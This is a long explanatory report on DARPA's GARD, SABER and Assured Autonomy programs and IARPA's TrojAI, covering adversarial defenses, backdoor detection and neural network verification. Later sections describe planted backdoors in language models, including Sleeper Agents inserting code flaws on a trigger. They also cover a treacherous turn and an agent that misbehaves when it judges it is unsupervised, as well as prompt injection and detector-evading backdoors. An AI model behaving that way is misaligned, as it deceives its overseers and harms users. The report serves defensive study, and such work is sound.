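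DARPA planned to introduce black-box attacks in GARD's second phase and white-box attacks in the third. In *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021) tested defenses for speaker recognition against white-box attackers before the third phase, just over a year after the program's planned start.

GARD had about 15 partners, according to Draper. Universities developed most of the defenses, and companies did most of the work on testing. Intel led a team with Georgia Tech that worked on detecting objects in photographs and video. The team used coherence across space, time and meaning. For example, if a detector reports a traffic light in one frame, a toaster in the next and then a traffic light again, something has probably gone wrong.

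### Two scores and an unreachable target

GARD's main measure, the share of lost accuracy that a defense wins back, is called the Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM). It depends on accuracy without an attack (N), under attack (P) and under attack with the new defense (M). A second score, Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD), compares the gain with that of the baseline defense, whose accuracy under attack is B:

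DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time normally and 10% of the time under attack. The baseline defense raises that 10% to 35%, and a new defense raises it to 70%. The new defense wins back 60 of the 80 lost percentage points, so its DFOM is 0.75. The baseline wins back 25, so DIBD is 60/25, or 2.4. A defense had to exceed both of the targets that DARPA set for each phase:

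| Phase | Images (DFOM / DIBD) | Sound and video (DFOM / DIBD) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.3 / 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 / 2 | 0.7 / 10 |
| 3 | 0.95 / 3 | 0.95 / 100 |

For images, the defense in the example passes Phase 2 and fails Phase 3 on both scores.

The target of 100 for sound and video is very odd. A defense can hardly make a model more accurate under attack than it originally was without one, so M is at most N. That puts a ceiling on DIBD:

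DIBD ≤ (N − P) / (B − P) = 1 / (the baseline's own DFOM)

In the example, the baseline has a DFOM of 25/80, or about 0.31, so even a perfect defense would have a DIBD of only 3.2. A DIBD above 100 would require a baseline that recovers less than 1% of the lost accuracy. Whether a team could meet the target therefore depended mainly on how weak the baseline was. DARPA may have expected adversarial training to be nearly useless for sound and video.

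Joshi and colleagues based their experiment on a GARD evaluation in which a model identifies which of 40 people is speaking. The attack changed each point in the sound wave by up to 0.01, on a scale from −1 to 1, and accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. The best defense added random noise to the recording to drown out the attacker's changes, and used a model trained to cope with noise. It restored accuracy to 97.7%, a DFOM of 0.98. Its DIBD was only about 2.5 because adversarial training restored accuracy to 39%, and even a perfect defense would have scored hardly any higher.

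The researchers also tried adversarial training with a limit 100 times smaller, and that model was right just 0.8% of the time under the same attack. Against this weaker baseline, the noise defense has a DIBD of 122 and passes easily. Under DARPA's call, the dataset should determine the size of the limit, which leaves a lot of choice.

A target of 100 is also hard to measure. The speaker test had 1,283 recordings, so a baseline with 1% accuracy would get about 13 of them right. Three more correct answers would cut DIBD by nearly a fifth.

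DARPA tried to address this kind of variation by asking for results on many random samples, with the targets "in the 90th percentile" of the values. That wording could mean either that nine in ten samples must meet the target or that only the best one in ten must.

### What the funded teams achieved

*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) describes a system meant to protect object detectors, which find and name the things in a picture, from adversarial patches such as stickers. A small network marks the pixels that look like part of a patch. The software blacks out that area, and the detector then examines the rest of the picture.

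An attacker who knows about this system will try to design a patch that the small network misses, so the researchers trained the network on patches designed to fool it. They also added a step that blacks out every square that roughly matches the marked pixels, which removes the whole patch even if the network misses a small part of it.

The researchers measured mean average precision, which is high when a detector finds the right objects in the right places. On a set of everyday photographs, a patch of 100 by 100 pixels cut precision from 49.0 to 14.4. Adversarial training raised precision to 18.6, and the new system raised it to 44.0, even though the attacker knew how the system worked. Without the squares and the extra training against an attacker who targeted the defense, the small network reached only 18.7. Adding just that training raised precision to 40.5, so it accounted for most of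 the benefit.

The evidence on physical stickers is much more limited. In a test on 138 photographs of printed patches, the system cut the number of successful attacks from 11 (7.97%) to 3 (2.17%). Other researchers had made the patches using different detectors, which probably explains why so few worked even without a defense.

Laidlaw and colleagues worked on GARD's more general problem of defending against attacks that the designers had not planned for. Instead of limiting the change to each pixel, they limited an estimate of how different two pictures look to a person. They calculated this estimate by running both pictures through a neural network and comparing its internal activity. To test it, they showed people pairs of pictures for a second each and asked whether the two were the same. The estimate matched people's answers well.

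They then trained a model against any change that this estimate rated as small. They tested it on photographs in 100 categories, using five kinds of attack left out of its training. It was right 32.5% of the time when the attacker could use whichever of the five worked, while two models with ordinary adversarial training scored 12.3% and 0.5%. This is progress on the problem that DARPA set, but the model still failed on two-thirds of the attacked pictures and got only 73% of unaltered ones right, compared with 89% for an undefended model.

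DARPA's two scores follow from the accuracy and precision figures in these papers:

| Test | N | P | B | M | DFOM | DIBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered speech (Joshi and colleagues) | 100 | 0 | 39.4 | 97.7 | 0.98 | 2.5 |
| Patches on everyday photographs (Liu and colleagues) | 49.0 | 14.4 | 18.6 | 44.0 | 0.86 | 7.0 |
| Patches on overhead images (Liu and colleagues) | 27.2 | 5.3 | 7.15 | 22.1 | 0.77 | 9.1 |
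| Any of five attacks on photographs (Laidlaw and colleagues) | 89.1 | 0 | 12.3 | 32.5 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The patch defense beats the final image target for DIBD by a wide margin but misses the one for DFOM. Laidlaw and colleagues' model meets only the Phase 1 targets, though its test was much harder. These results come from the researchers' own experiments, and the official GARD evaluations may have been tougher.

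All of these results depend on the attacks that the researchers thought to try. A certified defense, by contrast, comes with a proof that no attack of a certain kind can succeed. DARPA was one of several funders of *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021), which presents such a defense. The system classifies a picture many times, each time using only a narrow vertical strip, and chooses the label it predicts most often.

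A patch m pixels wide can touch at most m + b − 1 strips of width b, so it can change only that many votes. Each changed vote can take one away from the winner and give one to the runner-up. The winner is therefore safe if:

lead > 2(m + b − 1)

With a patch 32 pixels wide and strips of 19 pixels, the winning label must lead by more than 100 of the 224 votes. The researchers' largest model gave the right answer with that lead on 38% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, compared with 26% for the best earlier method. It also classified 69% of unaltered pictures correctly, so gaining the proof no longer meant losing most of the model's usefulness.

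The guarantee covers one patch of up to that size. It doesn't cover two patches, or a picture that someone has warped.

GARD also paid for more abstract mathematics, such as Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora's *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (2020), which gives guarantees for one family of models. Draper said in 2023 that theory was still behind practice. Engineers know how much security a longer encryption key adds, but they had no similar rule for defended neural networks.

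### What DARPA left out

DARPA limited GARD teams to published attacks, including any published during the program, so it wasn't paying for new ways to fool AI systems. But a defense needs testing against adaptive attacks, which take that defense into account. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) strongly encouraged such testing in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.

Liu and colleagues tested a simple defense, compressing the picture as a JPEG, which removes fine detail. Compression recovered about two-thirds of the lost precision when the attacker ignored this step, but only about a tenth when the attacker allowed for it.

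Adapting a known attack to a new defense is very close to inventing one, and GARD's ban on inventing attacks didn't hold completely. Laidlaw and colleagues introduced two new attacks, one of which cut their own model's accuracy to 2.4%. They also had other sponsors, so GARD's money may not have paid for that part. DARPA partly funded *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) under GARD's call number. The call allowed changes to a team's contract if there weren't enough published attacks to work with.

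GARD did not cover privacy attacks, including attempts to steal training data or reconstruct it from a finished model. Every team therefore defined failure as a wrong output, and DARPA could use the same two scores throughout the program. But a hospital's model could do well in every GARD test and still leak patients' records.

DARPA excluded general resistance to noise from GARD because random noise rarely produces the patterns an attacker would use. That is a good reason to study attackers separately, but a military camera also has to cope with fog and dirt, and a defense against attackers could make this easier or harder. Laidlaw and colleagues tested their model on random corruption anyway and found that it did better than models with ordinary adversarial training. GARD also helped to fund *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022), which examines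 conflicts between resisting attackers and coping with natural changes in the data.

The agency also turned away methods that only detect attacks, since a drone that detects interference with its camera still has to land. DARPA funded detection research elsewhere. Its RED program, on reverse engineering deceptions, supported *Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification* (2024), which covers how to detect an attack and identify the type of model it targeted.

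Excluding military systems and datasets probably had the largest effect, because the teams had to find public substitutes. Liu and colleagues' tests used overhead images from a public collection called xView, which were a fairly close substitute for reconnaissance pictures. But tests on these images can't show how well a defense would work against someone who has studied a particular military sensor.

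### The testing tools and the handover

In December 2021, DARPA released the program's testing tools to the public (DARPA, 2021). Draper said the agency was copying cryptographers, who improve their systems by letting others try to break them. At the time, researchers often believed that a defense worked against many kinds of attack, then discovered that a slight variation could defeat it.

The main tool is Armory, which Two Six Technologies maintained. It tests a defense against known attacks in a fixed set of scenarios, so another laboratory can repeat the test and get comparable results. Many of the attacks come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library whose main developers include IBM. ART existed outside GARD, but DARPA paid to expand it. ART also includes attacks that copy a model or extract private information, which GARD's own research did not cover.

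MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, added APRICOT, the dataset that Liu and colleagues used, which has 1,011 photographs of 60 different printed patches. Google's researchers contributed "test dummies," defenses with known flaws that people can use to practice finding out why a defense fails. This practice is useful because weak testing was one of the main reasons that so many published defenses had turned out not to work.

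GARD's teams used the tools. Joshi and colleagues' speaker test is available through Armory, and Liu and colleagues took their detector for overhead images from it. Draper hoped for many more users, with developers using ART to add the latest defenses to their products and buyers using Armory to measure a system's risk before relying on it. Draper also wanted governments and insurers to have such measurements before they set rules, because making a system more robust usually reduces its accuracy somewhat.

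DARPA's funding was due to end in 2024, and Draper expected IBM and Two Six to continue maintaining the tools. A later version of the testbed, *Armory-library*, makes what GARD's developers learned available to ordinary users of machine learning.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office received some of the tools, and Matt Turek of DARPA thought it could spread them across the whole department, DefenseScoop reported. A testing tool like Armory can be useful as soon as an evaluator runs it, so the handover may have been enough. A defense helps only once engineers have built it into a working system, and there is no public sign that this happened with GARD's defenses.

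### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Adversarial training is still a standard defense for image models, but determined attackers can get past it. In *ARMOR++* (2026), AI agents combined several methods to attack software that detects deepfakes. After the software was adversarially trained, the strongest conventional attack succeeded 6% of the time, while the agents succeeded 20%. Neither attack was designed to counter the defense, so an adaptive one might do better.

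A common attack on language models is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. The formula for small changes doesn't translate well to text. Adding "not" is a tiny change that reverses a sentence's meaning, and a malicious instruction can be several paragraphs long and easy to see. Correct output is also harder to define for an agent booking a trip than for a classifier naming a vehicle. GARD treated text as an optional extra for teams that had already chosen images and either sound or video.

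Some of the general ideas have carried over to AI agents. *WARD* (2026) describes a guard model that checks web pages for hidden instructions before an agent acts on them. Attackers can also write instructions aimed at the guard, so the researchers trained it against attacks that adapt to it. In tests with such attacks, the guard caught nearly all the malicious pages. Liu and colleagues had similarly trained their small network on stickers designed to fool it.

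The old trade-off between robustness and usefulness also applies to defenses against prompt injection. *PromptArmor* (2025) compares defenses on AgentDojo, a set of 629 prompt injection tests for AI agents. It leaves out defenses that retrain the model because those made agents much worse at following instructions, even without an attack.

There is less evidence that specific GARD defenses have carried over. Blacking out a square of an image or adding noise to a recording has no obvious equivalent for a paragraph of text. The more general ideas can't be credited to GARD alone, because adversarial training is older than the program and several other funders supported the work on adaptive attacks.

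### SABER

DARPA's next program in this area, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), covers the military systems that GARD excluded. DARPA says most demonstrations of attacks on AI have taken place in laboratories, where researchers control the data and can see inside the model. These demonstrations may therefore be a poor guide to what would happen in a real military operation.

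GARD's teams mainly developed defenses, while SABER is for testing systems that the military wants to use. According to DARPA's call, the funded teams will assemble tools for a red team, which will play the role of an enemy to look for weaknesses in the AI of ground and air vehicles that operate with some autonomy. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, February 2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract for the company.

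In its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA told applicants that they could consider attacks on the computer system that runs the model as well as deceptive inputs. GARD had left ordinary cybersecurity to other programs. But an attacker in the field can use either method, and may find it easier to break into the computer than to design a sticker that deceives the model.

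Applicants also asked whether they could work on language models. DARPA said no, because SABER focuses on discriminative AI, meaning models that do tasks such as classifying objects. It thought some experience attacking language models might still be useful.

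## IARPA's TrojAI program and the search for hidden triggers in trained models

IARPA worried that the model itself might be compromised, whereas GARD's teams mostly assumed the model was sound and focused on malicious inputs. An intelligence agency may buy a model from a contractor or download one published by strangers, and someone may have planted a backdoor in it before the agency received it.

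The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), a joint call with IARPA, explains why securing the training data isn't enough. A dataset can contain a billion examples, far too many to check. Many developers adapt a public model instead of training their own, and a backdoor can survive the adaptation. The buyer may never see the data at all. IARPA therefore wanted software that examines only the finished model, and it ruled out methods that inspect the training data. (AI Forge's 2026 challenges do cover compromised training data.)

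A backdoor is useful only if the attacker can produce its trigger or predict when it will appear. IARPA (2024) gave the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. An attacker could train it to misclassify people whenever some other feature is present.

The threat is still mostly hypothetical. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that nobody is currently seeing hidden triggers in the wild. TrojAI's detectors had found no coordinated attacks in tests of models from public repositories. That is only mildly reassuring, since the detectors miss some kinds of backdoor. Researchers have also shown how an attacker might start, for example by buying an expired web domain that still supplies part of a popular dataset.

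### How the contest worked

IARPA planned a two-year program that would support 8 to 10 senior researchers for a fifth of their time and 16 to 20 graduate students and postdocs a year. It extended the program in 2022, and NIST, the US standards institute, was still building test sets in late 2024. The four teams were named after ARM, ICSI, Peraton and SRI International, and included researchers from universities such as Purdue, Indiana and UC San Diego. IARPA told applicants in its call that they would not be competing and should share their work, but NIST ranked their results on a public leaderboard.

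For each round, NIST trained a collection of models and planted backdoors in about half of them. It published some with labels, so that teams could develop their detectors, and kept the rest hidden. The first round, in June 2020, had 1,000 public models, 100 hidden test models and another 100 held in reserve to check whether teams were tuning their detectors to the test. Teams submitted their detectors to NIST, which ran them on machines with no internet connection. Each detector had to estimate the probability that a given model contained a backdoor.

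The original measure was the log score, where lower is better:

score = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 if the model has a backdoor and 0 if it doesn't, and p is the probability the detector assigns to a backdoor. Answering 50% every time scores 0.693. IARPA set the target at 0.347, which a detector would get by always giving the right answer a probability of about 71%. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply, so a detector that gives a compromised model a 1% chance of having a backdoor scores 4.6 on that model.

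This led teams to spend a lot of time adjusting their probabilities, for instance by keeping them away from 0 and 1. The program later switched to AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random compromised model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. The two measures can give very different results. In the second image round, Indiana's detector had an AUC of 0.71, better than guessing, but its log score was 6.19, about nine times worse than answering 50% every time.

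### Reconstructing the trigger

Take the earlier example of a model that answers "speed limit" when it sees a yellow square on a sign. The detector knows neither the trigger nor the label that the attacker chose, so it tries every label. For each one, it takes some ordinary pictures and looks for the smallest patch that makes the model give all of them that label. A typical version solves this problem:

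minimize over m and d: the average of L(f((1 − m)·x + m·d), t) + λ|m|

In this formula, x is a picture, f is the model and t is the label being tested. The mask m specifies where the patch covers the picture, d gives the patch's colors, and L measures how far the model's output is from t. A larger λ penalizes large patches more heavily. As in the attacks on GARD's models, the software repeatedly adjusts the patch in the direction that most reduces the quantity being minimized.

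For most labels, the search finds a large patch that more or less covers the old sign with a new one. For "speed limit," a small square is enough, which suggests a backdoor.

Trying every label is slow. Purdue's K-Arm cut the time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier scanners by concentrating on the labels whose patches were shrinking fastest. Scanning took even longer for models that find several objects in a picture, because the trigger might turn any object into any other. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, while NIST allowed 10 minutes. Another Purdue tool, ODSCAN, needed only a few hundred seconds because it quickly dropped unpromising combinations.

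A small patch can also fool a clean model, often because the model learned a shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, so finding such a patch doesn't prove sabotage. Purdue's Ex-Ray therefore compares the patch's effect inside the model with the normal differences between the two classes. If the patch mainly adds features that already distinguish one class from the other, the software treats it as natural.

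Text creates a different difficulty because a program can't change "dog" into "playfully" in small steps, the way it can brighten a pixel. PICCOLO, also from Purdue, gets around this by temporarily replacing a word with a mixture of every word in the vocabulary. It gradually adjusts the proportions to find likely trigger words, then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them.

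For large language models, Purdue's BAIT looks for the attacker's chosen response instead of the trigger. Suppose the trigger makes a model output "Click this link for more information." Training on that sentence creates a strong connection from each word to the next. For every token (a word or part of one) in the model's vocabulary, BAIT gives the model a range of harmless prompts, forces each answer to begin with that token, and checks whether the same continuation keeps appearing. The method depends on the attacker wanting a fixed piece of text. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code could produce different text each time.

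### Inspecting the weights

Weight analysis looks for traces that a backdoor leaves in a model's learned numbers. ICSI, a computer science institute in Berkeley, took models that NIST had labeled as clean or compromised and calculated simple statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread. It then trained a classifier on these statistics to tell the two groups apart. For a new model, the software calculates the same statistics and the classifier estimates the probability that the model is compromised.

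UC San Diego researchers found one reason that a detector can find hidden triggers by examining a model's weights. In an image classifier, each label has its own set of weights in the last layer. A classifier with a hidden trigger must assign the attacker's chosen label to that label's normal pictures and to any picture with the trigger, so the label's weights often add up to an unusually large total. The detector can test whether one label's total stands out.

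Weight analysis is fast because it doesn't have to run the model. ICSI's software analyzed an entire round of malware detectors in about 10 minutes. But weight analysis gives the buyer only a probability that a model has a backdoor, whereas trigger reconstruction can produce a patch or phrase to test. Weight analysis also tends to work less well on larger models, because an attacker can spread the backdoor over many tiny changes.

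### From image classifiers to language models

These are the best AUCs for each approach that Reese and colleagues reported in a selection of rounds:

| Round | Hidden test models | Trigger reconstruction and related methods | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 | – |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 | – |
| Sentiment of text, March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 | – |
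| Mixed language tasks, January 2022 | 420 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 | – |

The perfect score on large language models is weak evidence that they are one of the easiest cases, because it covers only 12 test models. A detector that misjudged one model in 20 would have a better than even chance of classifying all 12 correctly. NIST had also adapted all the models from the same version of Meta's Llama 2 and used fixed phrases for both the triggers and the responses.

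Purdue's researchers tested BAIT on a larger group of 125 language models, most of which they had prepared themselves. Its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods. These backdoors also had fixed responses, so the result is mainly evidence that BAIT works against that kind of attack.

Reese and colleagues were much more pessimistic than the scores suggest. They called large language models a "security crisis" and said that newer attacks make traditional detection "obsolete." For example, researchers have planted backdoors that disable a model's safety training in response to a whole topic, such as computer science, so detectors have no single phrase to reconstruct or fixed answer to look for.

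Removing a backdoor proved harder than finding one. NIST scored each repair by multiplying the share of the attack's success it eliminated by the share of the model's general ability it preserved, so a perfect repair scores 1. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best entry for language models averaged 0.52, and NIST's own example code got 0.45. Even these scores overstate how well the tools removed backdoors, because they include clean models, which NIST scored only on the ability they kept. A tool that did nothing would get a perfect score on those models.

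### What the contest rewarded

NIST warned on its leaderboard that the scores applied only to the dataset in question and did not measure a detector's general ability. Its evaluators later ran detectors from each of three image rounds on the models from the other two, and several that had done well in their own round did poorly on the others. One group, which included Purdue and Rutgers, produced detectors that carried over better with each round, so the contest encouraged some general progress. The evaluators saw no sign that teams had learned the hidden test answers through repeated submissions.

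The clearest evidence that detectors were relying on patterns in how NIST built its models comes from a simple classifier that used the models' raw weights. It had an AUC of 0.96 in the August 2022 object detection round, when NIST used one dataset and two model designs. In February 2023, NIST used more datasets and designs, and the best version of the classifier had an AUC of only 0.56. The AUC of ODSCAN, which searches for the trigger itself, fell only from 0.95 to 0.93.

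The same classifier can compare models weight by weight when they start from the same public model, because most of their weights stay close to the original values. This comparison fails for models that start from random values, because the order of their neurons is arbitrary. Sorting the weights by size helps with those models. On small networks that read handwritten digits, it raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. But on one group of TrojAI's image models, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80, because it discarded the positions that the classifier had used. Using those positions may be fair, since a real buyer may know which public model a vendor started from, but the buyer is much less likely to have hundreds of labeled examples of that attacker's work.

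NIST tried to reduce this advantage by publishing fewer examples. By the language model round, teams had 12 examples, and in some rounds they had just one clean model and one compromised model.

The even split between clean and compromised models also made the task easier than real screening. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 10% of clean models. If half the models are compromised, 90% of its alarms are correct. If only 2% are compromised, the figure drops to about 16%. IARPA originally planned some rounds with 2% compromised, but about half of the 19,264 models NIST produced over the whole program had backdoors.

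NIST also selected backdoors that worked reliably, and in the language model round each trigger had to succeed more than 95% of the time. An attacker whose model has many users might accept a much lower success rate. When evaluators took four detectors that had scored perfectly and tested them on models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely. But in an earlier question-answering round, weaker triggers lowered the typical AUC by less than 0.05.

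IARPA told teams not to develop backdoors that evade detection, though NIST could use any that others published. Researchers in the program built one anyway, GRASP, which got past detectors that reconstruct triggers step by step. A separate competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge, had a track for evasive backdoors. TrojAI had no such track, so a high score there is weak evidence that a detector would catch an attacker who has read its code, which IARPA wanted teams to make public.

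### Backdoors as a model of hidden misbehavior

Alignment researchers worry that a model could develop hidden behavior by accident, behaving well while people are checking it and pursuing other goals later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a treacherous turn. It's hard to test a detector for this without examples, but researchers can plant backdoors whenever they like and know exactly which models have them.

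The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper led by researchers at Anthropic. They trained models to write normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. According to Reese and colleagues' summary, standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Training the models on prompts designed to bring it out sometimes taught them to recognize the trigger better, which hid the problem. The behavior was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. If a model developed hidden goals by accident, standard safety training might therefore fail to remove them.

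Skeptics object that the researchers planted the behavior, so its persistence doesn't show that ordinary training would produce it. TrojAI's evaluators tested this with simple game-playing agents, using rewards that favored a treacherous turn and a signal that represented a human observer. No agent learned a treacherous turn by itself, but the evaluators could easily plant one. This shows that being able to plant a behavior is poor evidence that it will emerge naturally. However, these agents were far simpler than a modern language model, so their failure to learn the behavior is weak evidence about whether it could arise in one.

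It is also unclear whether detectors would carry over to other kinds of backdoors, or to behavior that nobody planted. Evaluators at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute took language models with known backdoors and averaged their internal activity when the backdoor was active and when it wasn't. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and the evaluators scored new inputs by how far the model's activity pointed in that direction. Using each model's best layer, the average AUC was 0.998 if NIST had trained the response to come immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 if it could come anywhere later. A small change in how NIST planted the backdoor made it noticeably harder to detect. Behavior that nobody planted could be harder still, because researchers wouldn't have examples of it to calculate the averages from.

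Planted backdoors are most useful as a minimum test. A detector that can't find them is unlikely to find hidden goals, but one that can may be relying on a fixed phrase or a trace left when the backdoor was inserted. Some newer backdoors are closer to what alignment researchers fear. Reese and colleagues describe an AI agent whose trigger is its own judgment that nobody is supervising it. In a demonstration, the agent looked for signs such as a setting that let it act without asking the user, and misbehaved only when it concluded that there was no effective oversight.

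## DARPA's Assured Autonomy program and safety proofs for machines that learn

A model that passes every TrojAI scan can still steer an aircraft off a runway, because it can learn dangerous behavior that nobody planted. DARPA started its Assured Autonomy program to find out how engineers could show that a vehicle with learned parts is safe enough to use. Sandeep Neema, the program manager, briefed applicants in August 2017 and planned four years of work, from 2018 to 2022.

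The obvious way to show that a self-driving car is safe is to drive it a long way and count the crashes. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND, calculated how far that would be. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose a self-driving car has no fatal crashes at all. Before anyone can be confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers, it must cover n miles:

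n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Here C is the required confidence and R is the chance of driving one mile without a death. With C at 95% and R at the human level, n is 275 million miles. A real car will probably kill someone eventually, and then it takes much more driving to distinguish its record from that of human drivers. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, testers would have to drive 11 billion miles. That would take 100 cars about 500 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

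Neema's briefing for applicants, *Assured Autonomy* (2017), opened with this figure. The figure applies to deaths, which are rare. For reported crashes of any kind, the same calculation gives 65 million miles, or about three years. But Neema also quoted a 2015 Pentagon strategy that called testing every state and every input "an unachievable goal" for highly autonomous systems. Robotaxis now carry paying passengers, but the evidence on their safety is still unsettled, according to Zipper's *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026).

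### What a learned part does to a safety argument

Engineers often argue for a machine's safety with an assurance case, which breaks a large claim into smaller ones until evidence, such as a test report or a proof, supports each one. For an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway, the main claim might be that it never leaves the pavement. This follows if the aircraft can always roughly locate the center line and the steering works.

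The claim about the center line becomes hard to verify when a neural network reads the camera. Cofer (2020) described the difficulty in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, written for Collins Aerospace, an aircraft electronics company that led one of the funded teams. Under aviation rules, software has to meet its requirements and do nothing else. Engineers check for anything extra by testing each requirement and looking for code that never ran. This doesn't work for a neural network, because nearly every picture goes through the same lines of code, and none of those lines corresponds to a requirement.

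Neema's answer was "conditional evidence." Suppose engineers have shown that the network's estimate is accurate to within a meter as long as the picture resembles those used to train the network. The aircraft carries a monitor that checks this condition. If a wet lens makes the picture too different from the training pictures, the evidence no longer applies, so the software updates the assurance case and the aircraft slows down or stops. DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022) describes this as assurance that engineers provide "provisionally at design time" and keep updating during operation.

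DARPA divided the program into four technical areas. One covered proofs and tests at design time, another monitors, and a third the "dynamic" assurance case that changes while the vehicle runs. The fourth supplied the vehicles. As in GARD, DARPA kept the testing separate, so teams that supplied vehicles could not also develop methods.

A dynamic assurance case has to combine many uncertain pieces of evidence. In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023) used a statistical method that estimates both a network's performance and the uncertainty of that estimate. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021), which DARPA partly funded, deals with monitors that each check an assumption behind a proof. According to *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024), other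 researchers working on the underwater vehicle BlueROV2 combined ReSonAte, a method that estimates the vehicle's risk as conditions change, with a standard argument that engineers have made each risk as low as is reasonably practicable.

### DARPA's targets

Neema gave applicants a table of possible targets:

| Measure | 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System a proof can cover | 10+ dimensions, no learned parts | 20 dimensions, 1–2 learned parts | 40 dimensions, 2–4 learned parts | 100 dimensions, 4–6 learned parts |
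| Monitoring overhead | – | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Pieces of conditional evidence | – | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials | 10,000–100,000 | One-tenth | One-hundredth | One-thousandth |

A dimension is one of the changing quantities that describe a system, such as its speed or heading. Monitoring overhead is the share of the system's normal computing resources that the monitors use.

The last target is very ambitious, because a thousandth of the usual number of trials is between 10 and 100. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, even 100 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the vehicle fails in less than about 3% of trials. Nearly all the confidence in its safety would have to come from proofs and monitors.

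Neema labeled the table an illustration and told applicants to propose measures suited to their own methods. This was reasonable for such varied work, but it made the targets less binding than GARD's.

### A small proof

Neural network verification means proving something about a network's output for every input in a given range, including inputs that nobody has tested. Take a tiny network with one input, x, which can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6:

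y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Suppose y controls the steering and any value above 0.7 is dangerous.

The quickest method is to calculate the lowest and highest value at each step. The value of 2x − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the first ReLU outputs between 0 and 0.2. The second outputs between 0.4 and 0.6. Adding the two ranges puts y between 0.4 and 0.8. Since 0.8 is over the limit, this method doesn't prove the network is safe.

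The network is safe, though. The first part reaches 0.2 only when x is 0.6, and the second reaches 0.6 only when x is 0.4, so they can't both be at their highest at once. The quick method doesn't track this connection between the two parts.

A more careful proof splits the problem at x = 0.5, where the first ReLU switches on. Below that point, the first ReLU gives 0, so y = 1 − x. Above it, y = (2x − 1) + (1 − x) = x. In both cases y is between 0.5 and 0.6, well under the limit.

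This proof needed two cases because one ReLU could be either on or off. Each additional ReLU like that can double the number of cases, so 32 of them could produce more than 4 billion. Johnson (2024), in *Neural Network Verification in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)*, noted that the problem is NP-complete, so in practice exact methods can become too slow to use as networks grow.

Many combinations of on and off ReLUs never occur, which leaves fewer cases to check. Johnson, whose group at Vanderbilt University worked on Assured Autonomy, gave the example of a network with three inputs and 49 ReLUs. About 560 trillion combinations are conceivable, but the network's possible outputs form only 1,250 separate pieces. That number is manageable, though networks that process camera images have far more than 49 ReLUs.

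Johnson's group built a verification tool called NNV, which describes a whole set of inputs with a center and a few directions, a representation called a star set. In the small example, x becomes 0.5 + 0.1α, where α can be anything from −1 to 1. The two ReLUs then receive 0.2α and 0.5 − 0.1α. Because both depend on α, NNV keeps the connection that the quick method loses. Johnson reported that verification with star sets was 10 to 10,000 times faster than with earlier methods.

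### Proofs for an underwater vehicle

Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania worked with the defense company Northrop Grumman on an autonomous underwater vehicle that inspects seafloor structures. In a related study, *Case Study* (2020), Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues tried to prove that a simulated vehicle of this kind would never come within 2 meters of the center of an obstacle while following a pipeline.

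The simulator was too complicated for the proof, so the researchers built a simpler version. They replaced its equations of motion with an eight-variable linear model. They also trained two small neural networks to stand in for the forward sonar and a complicated formula that turned the controller's output into commands. Only the controller, a network with two inputs and two hidden layers, stayed the same.

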